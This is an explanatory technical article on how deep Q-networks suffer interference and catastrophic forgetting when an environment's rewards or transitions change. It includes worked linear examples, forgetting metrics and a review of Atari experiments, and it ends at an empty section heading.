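# Catastrophic Forgetting and Interference in Deep Q-Networks When the Environment Changes

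## What a deep Q-network learns and what it means for its environment to change

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its neural network predicts how much long-run reward will follow each available action, and the program mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained it on seven Atari games. It has since become a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards.

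A single set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, produces all of its predictions. Training on new experience changes these weights, so it also changes predictions for situations that the new experience did not include. Researchers call this interference, or catastrophic forgetting when it causes the network to sharply lose an ability it had before. Both can occur even in a game whose rules never change. They get worse when an environment's rules change during training, for instance because a motor wears out, since the new experience then trains the network towards different predictions.

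### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, the learning program, and an environment, everything the agent acts on. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r$. The transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward.

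Gym's *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem, shows these parts at their simplest. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The state consists of the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$. There are three actions: push left ($a=0$), do nothing ($a=1$) and push right ($a=2$). The transition function is a short piece of physics,

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + (a-1)\,F - g\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1},$$

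with engine force $F = 0.001$ and gravity $g = 0.0025$. The reward is −1 for every step, so a faster climb scores better. At $x = 0$, partway up the right-hand slope, gravity takes 0.0025 from the velocity at each step while the engine adds only 0.001. The car therefore cannot drive straight up. It has to roll back up the opposite slope first to gather speed, and the agent has to discover this.

A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The correct value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.98$, if a car needs 100 more steps to reach the flag, its best action has a value of $-(1 + 0.98 + \dots + 0.98^{99})$, or about −43.4. The agent does not know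 $Q^*$, so it learns by correcting its estimates, the Q-values $Q(s,a)$.

Q-learning, the older algorithm on which DQN builds, corrects them with a relation that the true values satisfy: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After each step the agent forms a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ a fraction of the way towards it. The gap $y - Q(s,a)$ is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Suppose the current estimate is −40, the reward is −1 and the best estimate in the next state is −44. The target is then −1 − 43.12 = −44.12, and the TD error is −4.12. Because the target contains one of the agent's own estimates, researchers call this bootstrapping. An error in the value of $s'$ passes into the value of $s$, and so does a correction.

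*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) restates the result that Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action reaches $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of the corrections shrinks to zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) adds that $P$ and $R$ must not vary over time, which is the condition that matters most here.

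### The DQN loss

No table can hold the states of an Atari game. Mnih and colleagues gave their network four successive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels as its input, and the number of possible inputs of that kind is astronomical. The network replaces the table. It takes the state as input and has one output for each action, so a single pass yields all the Q-values for that state. In the form that became standard in 2015, training minimises the loss

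$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

$\theta$ is the weights being trained, $\theta^-$ is an older copy of them, and $D$ is a store of past transitions, each a record of state, action, reward and next state. The expression inside the large brackets is the TD error. If a transition ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task), the target is the reward alone. Each training step draws a small batch of transitions from $D$, treats the targets as constants and shifts $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the squared errors.

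Bagus and Gepperth (2022), in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*, point out the difference between a Q-table and a DQN that causes most of the difficulty. Updating a table changes only one entry, whereas updating a DQN changes all its trainable weights and so generally changes the Q-values of states that were not in the batch.

### What replay, the target network and random actions were for

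The store $D$ is the replay buffer. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, proposed replaying old experience because using a transition only once is wasteful, especially if it is rare or hard to obtain, and because repetition spreads credit back to earlier actions faster. Mnih and colleagues had two further reasons. First, successive moments of a game are nearly alike, so training on them in order is inefficient and makes the updates noisy. Random batches from the buffer break up the sequence. Second, the agent's choices determine what data it gets next. If the network predicts the highest value for moving left, most of the new data come from the left-hand side of the screen, and if it then comes to favour moving right, most come from the right. This feedback can trap the network in a poor solution or make its values diverge.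 Sampling from a buffer of the last million frames reduces the feedback by averaging over many past versions of the agent's behaviour.

The target network is the older copy $\theta^-$. The 2013 algorithm computed its targets with the same weights it was training, so every update also changed the targets. The 2015 version refreshes the copy only periodically. Roderick and colleagues explain that this gives the network a stable target and enough time to fit it.

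Tabular and deep Q-learning both need exploration, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may never find out that it has underrated another one. An epsilon-greedy agent therefore takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of a ten-million-frame run and then kept it there, on the reasonable assumption that an agent in a fixed game has less to discover as it goes on.

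The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still explains the stability of DQN by replay and the target network. Both were meant to counter instability that learning itself causes while the game stays the same. Lin wrote in 1992 that replay helps only if the laws of the environment do not change, or at least not rapidly, since otherwise past experience "may become irrelevant or even harmful". After a change, a DQN keeps training on transitions from the old rules until newer ones push them out of the buffer.

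### Changes of transitions and changes of rewards

Padakandla describes a changing environment as a series of decision problems that share their states and actions and differ only in $P$ and $R$. The environment switches from one problem to the next at changepoints $T_1, T_2, \dots$, and the period between two changepoints is a regime. The description also covers the ordinary fixed problem, which has no changepoints, and an environment that changes at every step. Drift is the general word for such changes, whether sudden or gradual.

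A weakening engine changes the transitions, so the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. If the force $F$ in the car problem falls from 0.001 to 0.00075, one push to the right from rest at $x = -0.5$, near the bottom of the valley, gives a velocity of 0.00057 instead of 0.00082, about 30% less. The reward is still −1 per step, but the correct Q-values change because the climb takes longer. If a car that needed 100 steps now needs 150, its true value falls from −43.4 to −47.6. The best action may change too, since a swing that used to carry the car over the top now falls short.

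An environment's rewards can change while its physics stays the same. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the agent fires small engines to set a spacecraft down on a pad. It earns reward for getting closer to the pad, 100 points for a safe landing and −100 for a crash. In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) built a version with two pads in which the rewarded pad switches from time to time. Gravity and the engines work as before. The target pad changes colour on the screen, but colour is not among the eight numbers that the agent observes, so it can learn of the switch only from its rewards.

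Either kind of change replaces the rule from which DQN computes its targets. Bootstrapping spreads the effect far beyond the place of the change. When a landing pad stops giving reward, the Q-values become wrong for the final touchdown and for every earlier moment of the descent towards it. Correcting them takes time because the targets come from the older copy of the weights, which Störck and colleagues refreshed every 250 steps in their lander experiment. If the correction spread by bootstrapping alone, one transition further back with each refresh, it would need about 50,000 steps to reach the start of a 200-step descent. Generalisation between similar states shortens this, though it can also spread errors.

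### Four effects and the measurement that shows each

*GB-DQN* (2025), which proposes an ensemble of networks for changing environments, lists "abrupt performance degradation, slow recovery, or catastrophic forgetting" as consequences of drift. A fourth consequence is losing the ability to learn. The notation $p_{i,j}$ from *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can distinguish these four. It is the agent's score in regime $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, after the agent has trained through regimes 1 to $i$.

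**The immediate drop** is the difference between $p_{1,1}$ and $p_{1,2}$, the agent's scores under the old and new rules with its weights frozen at the changepoint. Because the weights have not changed, none of this drop is forgetting. The agent has kept its old predictions, and they do not fit the new rules. Part of the drop may also come from the new task being harder, rather than from any failure of the agent. A weaker car, for example, needs more steps even under perfect control, so the comparison also needs the score of an agent trained only in the new regime.

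**Slow recovery** shows in the recovery time, the number of steps until the return (the total reward of an episode) regains a stated level. The survey gives a related measure, forward transfer, which compares the area under the learning curve with that of an agent starting from scratch:

$$FT = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}.$$

If the experienced agent averages 0.4 over the new regime and the fresh one 0.6, forward transfer is −0.5, meaning the earlier training did harm. A control run with no environment change is also necessary, because a DQN's score can fall without one. Roderick and colleagues report that a DQN can average over 400 points on the Atari game Breakout and then, after more training on the same game, only about 200.

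**Loss of the ability to learn**, or loss of plasticity, is a decline in how well the network can still learn after long training. *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures plasticity as the average of $p_{j,j}$, the score in each regime directly after training in it. That average can also fall because later regimes are harder, so the test needs a comparison with a fresh network given the same training time in each regime. A single slow recovery is weak evidence of lost plasticity, because outdated Q-values are a bad starting point even for a network that still learns well. A deficit against fresh networks that widens over many changes is much better evidence.

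**Loss of skill in the old regime** is the only one of the four that cannot be observed in the current regime. The invented scores below are for two agents trained first in regime 1 and then in regime 2.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| End of regime 1, tested in regime 1 ($p_{1,1}$) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Start of regime 2, tested in regime 2 ($p_{1,2}$) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| End of regime 2, tested in regime 2 ($p_{2,2}$) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
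| End of regime 2, tested in regime 1 ($p_{2,1}$) | 0.30 | 0.85 |

A plot of return during training could look the same for both agents, starting at 0.90, falling to 0.20, and climbing to 0.80. Only a test under the old rules shows that agent A has lost most of its earlier skill. The survey's forgetting score, $\max(p_{1,1} - p_{2,1},\, 0)$, is 0.60 for A and 0.05 for B. Störck and colleagues report the return that agents collect as they train, so their results show the drop and the recovery but not how much the agents forgot.

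Whether A has failed depends on the problem. A way of driving that gets a weak car up the hill may well work for a strong one, so a good agent could keep both scores high. With the two landing pads, however, the agent cannot tell from its observations which pad gives the reward, and if the best action for the same observation differs between regimes, no single set of Q-values can be right for both. Störck and colleagues therefore treat discarding old values as desirable.

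Forgetting scores can also mislead. An agent that never learned regime 1 and scores 0.1 there can lose at most 0.1, so it will look more stable than one that fell from 0.9 to 0.6. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) calls this a floor effect and computes forgetting only on tasks that the agent had learned. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) warns that scores from the end of training miss earlier losses. An agent that trains in regime 1, then 2, then 1 again may finish with a good score in regime 1 even though it had lost the skill entirely in between, so it has to be tested periodically during training.

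McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic interference in 1989, before deep reinforcement learning existed. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment, in which a network mastered 17 sums involving the number one and then trained on sums involving two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. French also describes a less strict measure of forgetting called "savings", which is how much faster a network relearns the old material than it first learned it. Some networks that fail every test of recall relearn very quickly, while others have lost the material permanently. The equivalent test for a DQN is to restore the old regime and time the recovery.

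## How one update changes the values of other states: a calculation by hand

A short derivation gives the amount by which a single update to a DQN's shared weights changes the Q-value of every state and action.

### The gradient dot product

Let $x$ be the state-action pair on which the agent trains and $z$ any other pair. Write $\delta$ for the TD error at $x$. One gradient step on the DQN loss changes the weights to

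$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla Q(x),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ includes the factor of 2 that comes from differentiating the square. The gradient $\nabla Q(x)$ is a list with one number per weight, which gives the amount by which $Q(x)$ rises for each unit of increase in that weight. The step therefore moves each weight in proportion to its influence on $Q(x)$.

The new weights also produce a new Q-value at $z$. If the step is small, the change there is roughly the change in each weight times that weight's influence on $Q(z)$, summed over all the weights:

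$$Q(z;\theta') - Q(z;\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla Q(z)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) \;=\; \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla Q(z)\cdot\nabla Q(x).$$

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive this rule for batches from a replay buffer, where the change at $z$ is the average of the right-hand side over the pairs in the batch. The dot product of the two gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, is large when the same weights push both Q-values in the same direction and zero when no weight affects both. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls changes in values outside the batch "churn" and traces them to the same two quantities, the kernel and the TD error.

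A Q-table has one weight per entry. The gradient of an entry is 1 for its own weight and 0 for all others, so the dot product of two different entries is zero and the rule reduces to ordinary Q-learning. A network almost never has this property. Take one with a single hidden layer, $Q(x) = \sum_j u_j\,\sigma(h_j(x))$, where $h_j$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant (the bias), $\sigma$ is a fixed curve and $u_j$ is an output weight. Its dot product has two parts:

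$$\sum_j \sigma(h_j(x))\,\sigma(h_j(z)) \;+\; (x\cdot z+1)\sum_j u_j^2\,\sigma'(h_j(x))\,\sigma'(h_j(z)).$$

The first sum comes from the output weights and the second from the weights and biases of the hidden layer. A common remedy for forgetting is to make hidden units inactive for most inputs, which shrinks the first sum. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) points out that the second sum can stay large. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with $\sigma = \tanh$, $u = 1$, an input weight of 1 and a bias of 0. At the input 0 the unit's output is 0, so the first sum is 0 for every $z$. But a step there with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$ raises the bias to 0.1, and the prediction at the input 0.5 rises from 0.462 to 0.537. The rule gives a rise of 0.079, and the actual rise is 0.075.

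The rule assumes plain gradient descent. Many DQNs use optimisers with momentum, which also apply gradients from earlier batches, so the values at $z$ can keep changing after $x$ has left the batch.

### Two states that share a weight

For a linear Q-function, the gradient is the list of features, and Achiam and colleagues prove that the rule is exact in this case. We can therefore work through a full example by hand.

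Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with an action "go" that earns a reward and ends the episode, so the target is just the reward. The Q-value of "go" is the dot product of three weights with the features of the state, which are $(1,1,0)$ for A and $(1,0,1)$ for B. The first weight affects both states, the second only A, and the third only B. The weights are $(2,2,2)$, so both Q-values are 4, which matches the reward in each state.

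Suppose the reward at A drops to 0, the reward at B stays at 4, and for a while the agent visits only A. Its TD error there is $0 - 4 = -4$. With a learning rate of 0.25, one step changes the weights by $0.25 \times (-4) \times (1,1,0)$, to $(1,1,2)$. The value of A correctly falls to 2, but the value of B also falls, to 3. The rule gives the same changes. The dot product of A with itself is 2, so A changes by $0.25 \times (-4) \times 2 = -2$. The dot product of A with B is 1, so B changes by $-1$.

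Each further step halves the remaining error at A and lowers the value of B by half as much as the value of A. The weights converge to $(0,0,2)$, where the value of A is correct at 0 but the value of B is 2, although "go" at B still earns 4.

Three weights are enough for the new problem, since $(2/3, -2/3, 10/3)$ gives exactly 0 at A and 4 at B. Training on both states together reaches these weights. If every step adds the updates from both transitions, the value of B drops to 3 on the first step, stays there on the second, and then climbs back towards 4. The update on A still disturbs the value of B, but rehearsing B corrects it.

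| Training | Weights | Value of A (correct: 0) | Value of B (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | (2, 2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| One step on A | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| A alone, to convergence | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Then B alone | (1, 0, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| Then A alone | (1/2, −1/2, 3) | 0 | 3.5 |
| Then B alone | (3/4, −1/2, 13/4) | 0.25 | 4 |
| A and B together | (2/3, −2/3, 10/3) | 0 | 4 |

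Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, explain why training on one state does not reach the joint solution. When a linear model has more weights than it needs, gradient descent stops at the solution nearest to its starting point. Many sets of weights give A the value 0, and the nearest to $(2,2,2)$ is $(0,0,2)$, which is 2.83 away. The joint solution also gives A the value 0, but it is 3.27 away, so training on A alone does not reach it.

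The table also shows that alternating between the states eventually converges to the correct values. The error at the state not being updated halves with each switch, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The factor of one half is the cosine of the angle between the two feature lists, which is 60 degrees here. If the states were so alike that the cosine was 0.99, 37% of the error would remain after a hundred switches.

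Whether a shared weight helps or harms depends on the errors at both states. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) considers how an update at one state affects the loss at another. To first order, the effect is proportional to $\delta_x\,\delta_z$, the product of the two errors, times the dot product of the gradients. The update helps when the errors have the same sign. If the reward at B had also dropped to 0, the first step on A would have moved B from 4 to 3, in the right direction, without the agent visiting B. This is generalisation, the reason people use networks. In the example, the errors have opposite signs from the second step on, because A is still too high and B is already too low.

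In the first step, the error at B is zero, so the first-order effect on its loss is also zero, but its squared error still rises from 0 to 1. Any change to a value that is already correct increases its error. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines interference by the rise in squared TD error after an update, so its definition also covers the first step. How large such effects are in agents trained on Atari games has to be measured.

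### When a wrong value changes the agent's choice

An agent can still choose the best action when its Q-values are inaccurate, as long as that action has the highest value. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes forgetting in the Q-values from forgetting in the policy, meaning the actions chosen from those values, and favors measuring the latter.

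Give state B a second action, "stay", which earns 3 and has weights of its own. Before the change the agent rightly prefers "go", by 4 to 3. After one step on A the two actions tie. After the second step "go" has a value of 2.5 and the agent switches to "stay", losing 1 on every visit to B. (In a real DQN the two actions share hidden layers, so the value of "stay" would move as well, by an amount that depends on its own dot product with A.)

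The agent can now correct this mistake only by exploring. At B it predicts 3, takes "stay" and earns 3, so its TD error is zero. The only wrong prediction is for "go", which the agent now takes only at random. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, that happens on one visit in 20. Two tries are enough to lift the value of "go" from 2 to 3.5, so the repair takes about 40 visits to B if no new training on A interrupts it, and far more if $\epsilon$ is smaller.

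*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar loop in which capacity is short. The agent has to store three features in two dimensions, so some features must overlap. While it always chooses option S, the best arrangement overlaps two features that S never needs together. Option E does need them together and earns −0.5 under that arrangement, while S earns 0. If the agent chose E and refitted its features, E would earn 0.5. The agent therefore has no reason to leave S, even though its features are the best possible fit to its own data. The A/B example shows that one-sided data can cause such a trap even without a shortage of capacity.

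### Bootstrapping carries the error further

So far the damage is limited to B. We can now add a state C whose only action earns no reward and leads to B. C has its own weight, so gradients from A and B do not change it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct value of C is $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. After the training on A, the highest estimated value at B is 3, for "stay", so the next time the agent trains on the transition from C to B, the target is $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$.

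The path from C has not changed, since the step still leads to B and "go" at B still earns 4. The value of a state one step before C falls from 3.24 to 2.43 in the same way. The target network delays the fall until its next refresh but does not prevent it. If C had another exit worth 3.2, the agent would now take that exit and stop visiting B, so it would no longer try "go" even occasionally at random.

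Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, call this leakage propagation. They studied errors that arise where the true values jump sharply between neighbouring states and the network smooths the jump. For a simple chain of states, they proved that bootstrapping must spread these errors further. Regression on the rewards the agent collects does not spread them this way, because its targets do not contain the network's own estimates. Achiam and colleagues describe the general pattern for deep Q-learning. The Q-values of state-action pairs missing from the data change only through generalisation, and bootstrapping then passes the resulting errors to all the pairs that lead to them.

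### The same calculation for a change of transitions

Suppose the weights are again $(2,2,2)$, and "go" at A earns 0.4 and leads to a state G with a value of 4. The target at A is $0.4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4$, as before. Then the agent's engine weakens, and the same action only gets it as far as a state H with a value of 2. The reward is still 0.4, so the target falls to $0.4 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.2$. If G and H have their own weights, training on A lowers the value of A by 1.8 and the value of B by half as much, to 3.1. The agent still narrowly prefers "go" at B. If H is worth only 1, the target at A is 1.3, the value of B falls to 2.65 and the agent switches to "stay" there. It switches whenever the value of A falls by more than 2.

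The arithmetic of interference is therefore the same for both kinds of change, but the new target comes from a different source. After a reward change, the environment supplies the new number directly. After a transition change, the target depends on the agent's own estimate for H. If the old engine never left the agent in H, that estimate is whatever training on other states happened to produce. Any error in it passes first to A and then, through the shared weight, to B.

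### Correct overwriting and plain error

Training on A changed the estimated values of both A and B. The estimate at A went from 4 to 0, which is now correct, so losing the old value does harm only if the old reward comes back. The estimate at B went from 4 to 2, although the correct value is still 4. This error reduces reward at the next visit to B, whichever regime follows.

The distinction matters for judging an agent because a test under the old rules adds the two together. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports experiments on how much correct overwriting matters in prediction tasks with changing labels. A learner with a small memory forgot old labels faster than one with a large memory but did about equally well, because the old labels never recurred. When some did recur, a learner that the researchers reset completely at each change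 did only slightly worse than one that remembered, provided each task lasted long enough for quick relearning. Smaller networks gained more from forgetting.

A Q-table avoids the error at B because its dot products are zero, but it still overwrites A. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a table loses this way. The agent moved between the nodes of a graph by going back, left or right, and had to reach the easternmost node. After 2,500 training episodes, Graham altered some connections in the middle of the graph, which changed the transitions but not the goal, and trained the same table for another 2,500. The agent then had to cross the original graph from west to east. Across a hundred trials at each of three graph sizes, the number of steps it needed often differed little from before, but sometimes differed by thousands, up to about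 7,000.

So severe forgetting does not require a network. The size of these numbers deserves some caution, though, because Graham took the absolute difference in steps, which means an agent that improved on the original graph also counts as having forgotten. The agent also chose actions partly at random during the test runs, and its preference for higher Q-values was weak far from the goal. With Graham's discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps ahead is worth 0.12 and one 22 steps ahead 0.10. Under the test settings, the agent would choose an action leading to the nearer reward only about 1.26 times as often as one leading to the farther reward, so some long detours would have occurred without retraining.

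Graham mainly asked whether forgetting depends on how similar the two tasks are, and the trials gave no statistically significant evidence that similarity has an effect of its own. On the two smaller sizes, the most similar graphs produced the most forgetting on average, but there were few such pairs. Neural networks seem to behave differently, since two studies that Graham describes, from 2020 and 2021, found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity.

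Evron and colleagues derive the same pattern for linear models trained once on each of two tasks. Tasks with nothing in common use separate weights, so training on one does not affect the other. Nearly identical tasks must have nearly identical answers if a single set of moderately sized weights can solve both. Only tasks between these extremes share weights and still have substantially different answers. When training alternates between the tasks many times, nearly identical tasks keep the largest error because each switch removes so little of it. A changed reward breaks the link between similar inputs and similar answers. In the A/B example, the reward at A falls by 4 however much A resembles B, so the damage at B grows with the resemblance. The worst case for a DQN may therefore be two situations that look almost alike, of which only one has changed.

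### Why the network needs a signal of the regime

Joint training rescued the A/B example because A and B are different inputs. It cannot rescue an agent that has to remember both the old value of A and the new one. The input is the same in both regimes, and the network's one Q-value for "go" cannot be both 4 and 0. If a share $p$ of the training examples has the target 4 and the rest have 0, the squared error

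$$p\,(4-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2$$

is smallest at $q = 4p$. An even mixture gives 2, which is wrong in both regimes, and a replay buffer that holds transitions from before and after a change supplies just such a mixture. Extra layers or weights make no difference.

*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a pendulum. One task rewarded the agent for holding it at +90 degrees and the other for holding it at −90 degrees, and the agent could not observe which task it was in. An agent that kept the experience of both tasks in one buffer learned to hold the pendulum at 0 degrees, which suits neither task. The paper uses "interference" only for such incompatible tasks, a narrower use than the one here. The pendulum agent used a different algorithm from DQN, but the researchers also trained DQNs on five small mazes, several of which can look the same at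 the start. With a buffer large enough to hold data from all five, the DQN ended with a score of 0.01, though the reported range reached 0.61. A version with shared lower layers and a separate output layer for each maze scored 0.85 when the researchers told it which maze it was in.

To keep both values, an agent therefore needs some signal of the current regime. In the tabular case, it can keep a separate table for each regime. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) proposes Context Q-learning, which runs a statistical test for changes during learning and switches tables when it detects one. Kessler and colleagues had their agent identify the current maze on its own by comparing the TD errors of the separate output layers, since the layer that fits the current maze predicts the rewards best. This version scored 0.59 on the same five mazes.

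Recent experience often shows which regime the agent is in. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) lists several older methods that update a guess about the regime from recent observations, including belief states and estimates of when the last change occurred. In the car problem, a single push is enough to determine the engine's strength, because the gain in velocity depends on it and the effect of gravity is known from the position. A DQN can use this only if it receives the previous step and action as well as the current position and velocity. With the two landing pads, the agent has to attempt a landing, or at least an approach, before it can tell which regime it is in.

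A signal for the current regime makes it possible to store both values, but training in one regime can still damage the values learned in the other. Suppose we add two features to A, one that is 1 only in the old regime and one that is 1 only in the new regime, and start both of their weights at 0. The old and new versions of A still share two of their three active weights, so training the new version's value down to 0 lowers the old version's from 4 to 1.33. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of interference in a DQN trained in two separate 20-by-20 rooms, where the best route through one was the reverse of the best route through the other. The agent observed its position and the room number, so its input always identified which values applied. It trained in the first room for a third of the run and then moved to the second, and its performance in the first room collapsed. A linear Q-learner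 whose features for the two rooms did not overlap kept its performance in the first room but had to learn the second from scratch.

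## Interference within a single Atari game

In the worked example, changing the reward at A spoiled the value at B. The same thing can happen to a DQN in a game whose rules never change, because the agent's data change as it improves. At first the agent sees only the opening of the game. Once it plays well enough to reach later scenes, it trains on them with the same weights, which may spoil the values it learned for earlier scenes. A fixed game is therefore the control case for experiments with drift, since any forgetting in it can't be caused by a change in the game.

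### A second agent that starts where the first one stopped

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and rare rewards. They trained Rainbow, an extended DQN that, among other changes, replays transitions with large TD errors more often, and gave it a bonus reward for novelty. The agent quickly scored about 6,600 but never got past 6,660, even with further training.

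The researchers then copied the first agent's network into a second agent, which they called Memento. The second agent began every episode at the position where the first had stopped, and it trained only on what happened from there. Its updates could not alter the first agent's weights. The second agent reliably made progress and reached scores of up to 14,500. A second agent with new random weights also passed the plateau quickly, so the progress did not depend on what the first agent had learned.

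Training the original agent for longer did not have this effect, and neither did giving it a wider network with the capacity of two agents. Exploration did not seem to be the obstacle, because the original agent's replay buffer already held transitions from beyond the plateau. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the agent could not learn from these transitions without damaging its play in earlier rooms.

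They repeated the experiment across the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games. To choose a starting position automatically, they took an episode from the trained agent's buffer and used the moment when the agent first reached its highest score in that episode.

| Agent and modification | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, second agent from one position | +25.0% |
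| Rainbow, second agent from several positions | +11.9% |
| Rainbow, 400 million frames instead of 200 million | +3.3% |
| Rainbow, network of twice the capacity | +7.4% |
| DQN, second agent from one position | +17.0% |

The second Rainbow agent improved the score in 75% of the games. The paper's results for the larger network are inconsistent. The main text reports the 7.4% above, but an appendix caption reports no median improvement. Both figures are far below 25%.

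Besides having separate weights, the second agent always starts at the frontier, whereas the first has to play its way there in every episode and sometimes fails. The second agent therefore gets much more experience of the frontier, and mistakes in the early game don't affect it. Fedus and colleagues note the resemblance to Go-Explore, a 2019 method that made progress in hard games by returning to the edge of what it had explored and exploring from there. So the 25% gain combines the benefits of separate weights and a better start, and the controls for training time and network size do not separate the two. Testing a single network that started some episodes at the frontier and others at the beginning would have separated them.

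### Training on one part of a game and testing on the rest

In another experiment, Fedus and colleagues tested the weights more directly. They divided each game into segments by score, with all moments at the same score in one segment. They trained a Rainbow agent on one segment and recorded how the TD errors changed in the others. They kept the target network fixed, so any change in the errors came from the trained weights and not from moving targets.

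In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors in all of them. Results in Qbert were similar, except that errors in the opening segment consistently rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. By the dot-product rule, these segments must share weights, because otherwise training on one would not have changed the errors in the others. In Breakout the effects were mixed, but training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. That direction is more damaging because a player has to get through the early segments to reach the late ones.

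The pattern agrees with the first experiment, in which the second agent gained little in Pong and Qbert and much more in the other two games. However, the comparison covers only four games, and the researchers picked them for that contrast.

In the A/B example, training on both states together prevented the damage, and a replay buffer should do the same for the segments of a game. Fedus and colleagues therefore recorded which segments of Montezuma's Revenge the batches came from. Early on, the agent trained almost entirely on the first segment because it had not discovered any others. Later it trained on several at once, then mostly on the last. Once it had found them all, the mix of segments in its batches oscillated. Rainbow encourages these swings because it samples transitions with large TD errors more often, but uniform sampling can also produce them if the agent stays at the frontier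 long enough to fill the buffer with that part of the game.

### Networks that generalise too little

These results suggest that Q-networks generalise too widely, but Bengio and colleagues found that they can also generalise too little. They measured gradient alignment, the dot product of the gradients at two states, to see how far the benefit of an update spreads.

In Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest, researchers updated a network on one transition and measured the change in loss at moments up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network learned by regression towards the values of a trained expert, an update also reduced the loss at neighbouring moments, mainly those within about ten steps. With Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster, and with two of the optimisers, RMSProp and plain gradient descent, updates slightly increased the loss at neighbouring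 moments. The Q-learning network was behaving rather like a Q-table, which stores a separate value for each state and action.

They also compared image classifiers with agents that uncovered an image piece by piece before naming its class. Weaker alignment was associated with better generalisation to new images among the classifiers, but with worse generalisation among the value-learning agents, given enough training data. The trend among these agents was unclear when results from all training-set sizes were combined.

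Bengio and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping is responsible. Suppose a network assigns the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 to six successive states, with no rewards and a discount factor of 1. Each state's target is the next state's value, so every estimate except the last is 1 below its target. If the states share most of their weights, an update that raises one value also moves the others toward their targets. Now suppose the values are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. The errors are just as large, but their signs alternate, so strong sharing does harm because the same update moves about half of the values away from their targets.

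In Ms. Pac-Man, networks with strong gradient alignment and frequent sign changes between neighbouring states scored much worse than others. Training may therefore push the gradients of neighbouring states apart. Making the targets depend more on observed rewards and less on the network's own estimates kept these gradients more alike, which supports this explanation.

Both findings can be true of the same network. Bengio and colleagues examined how one update affects nearby moments, while Fedus and colleagues examined how continued training on one segment affects other whole segments. Many small changes can add up to a large error in a distant segment even if each update barely helps nearby states. Reducing the overlap between states could reduce interference, but a network without overlap needs separate experience of every state.

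### Measures that track falls in performance

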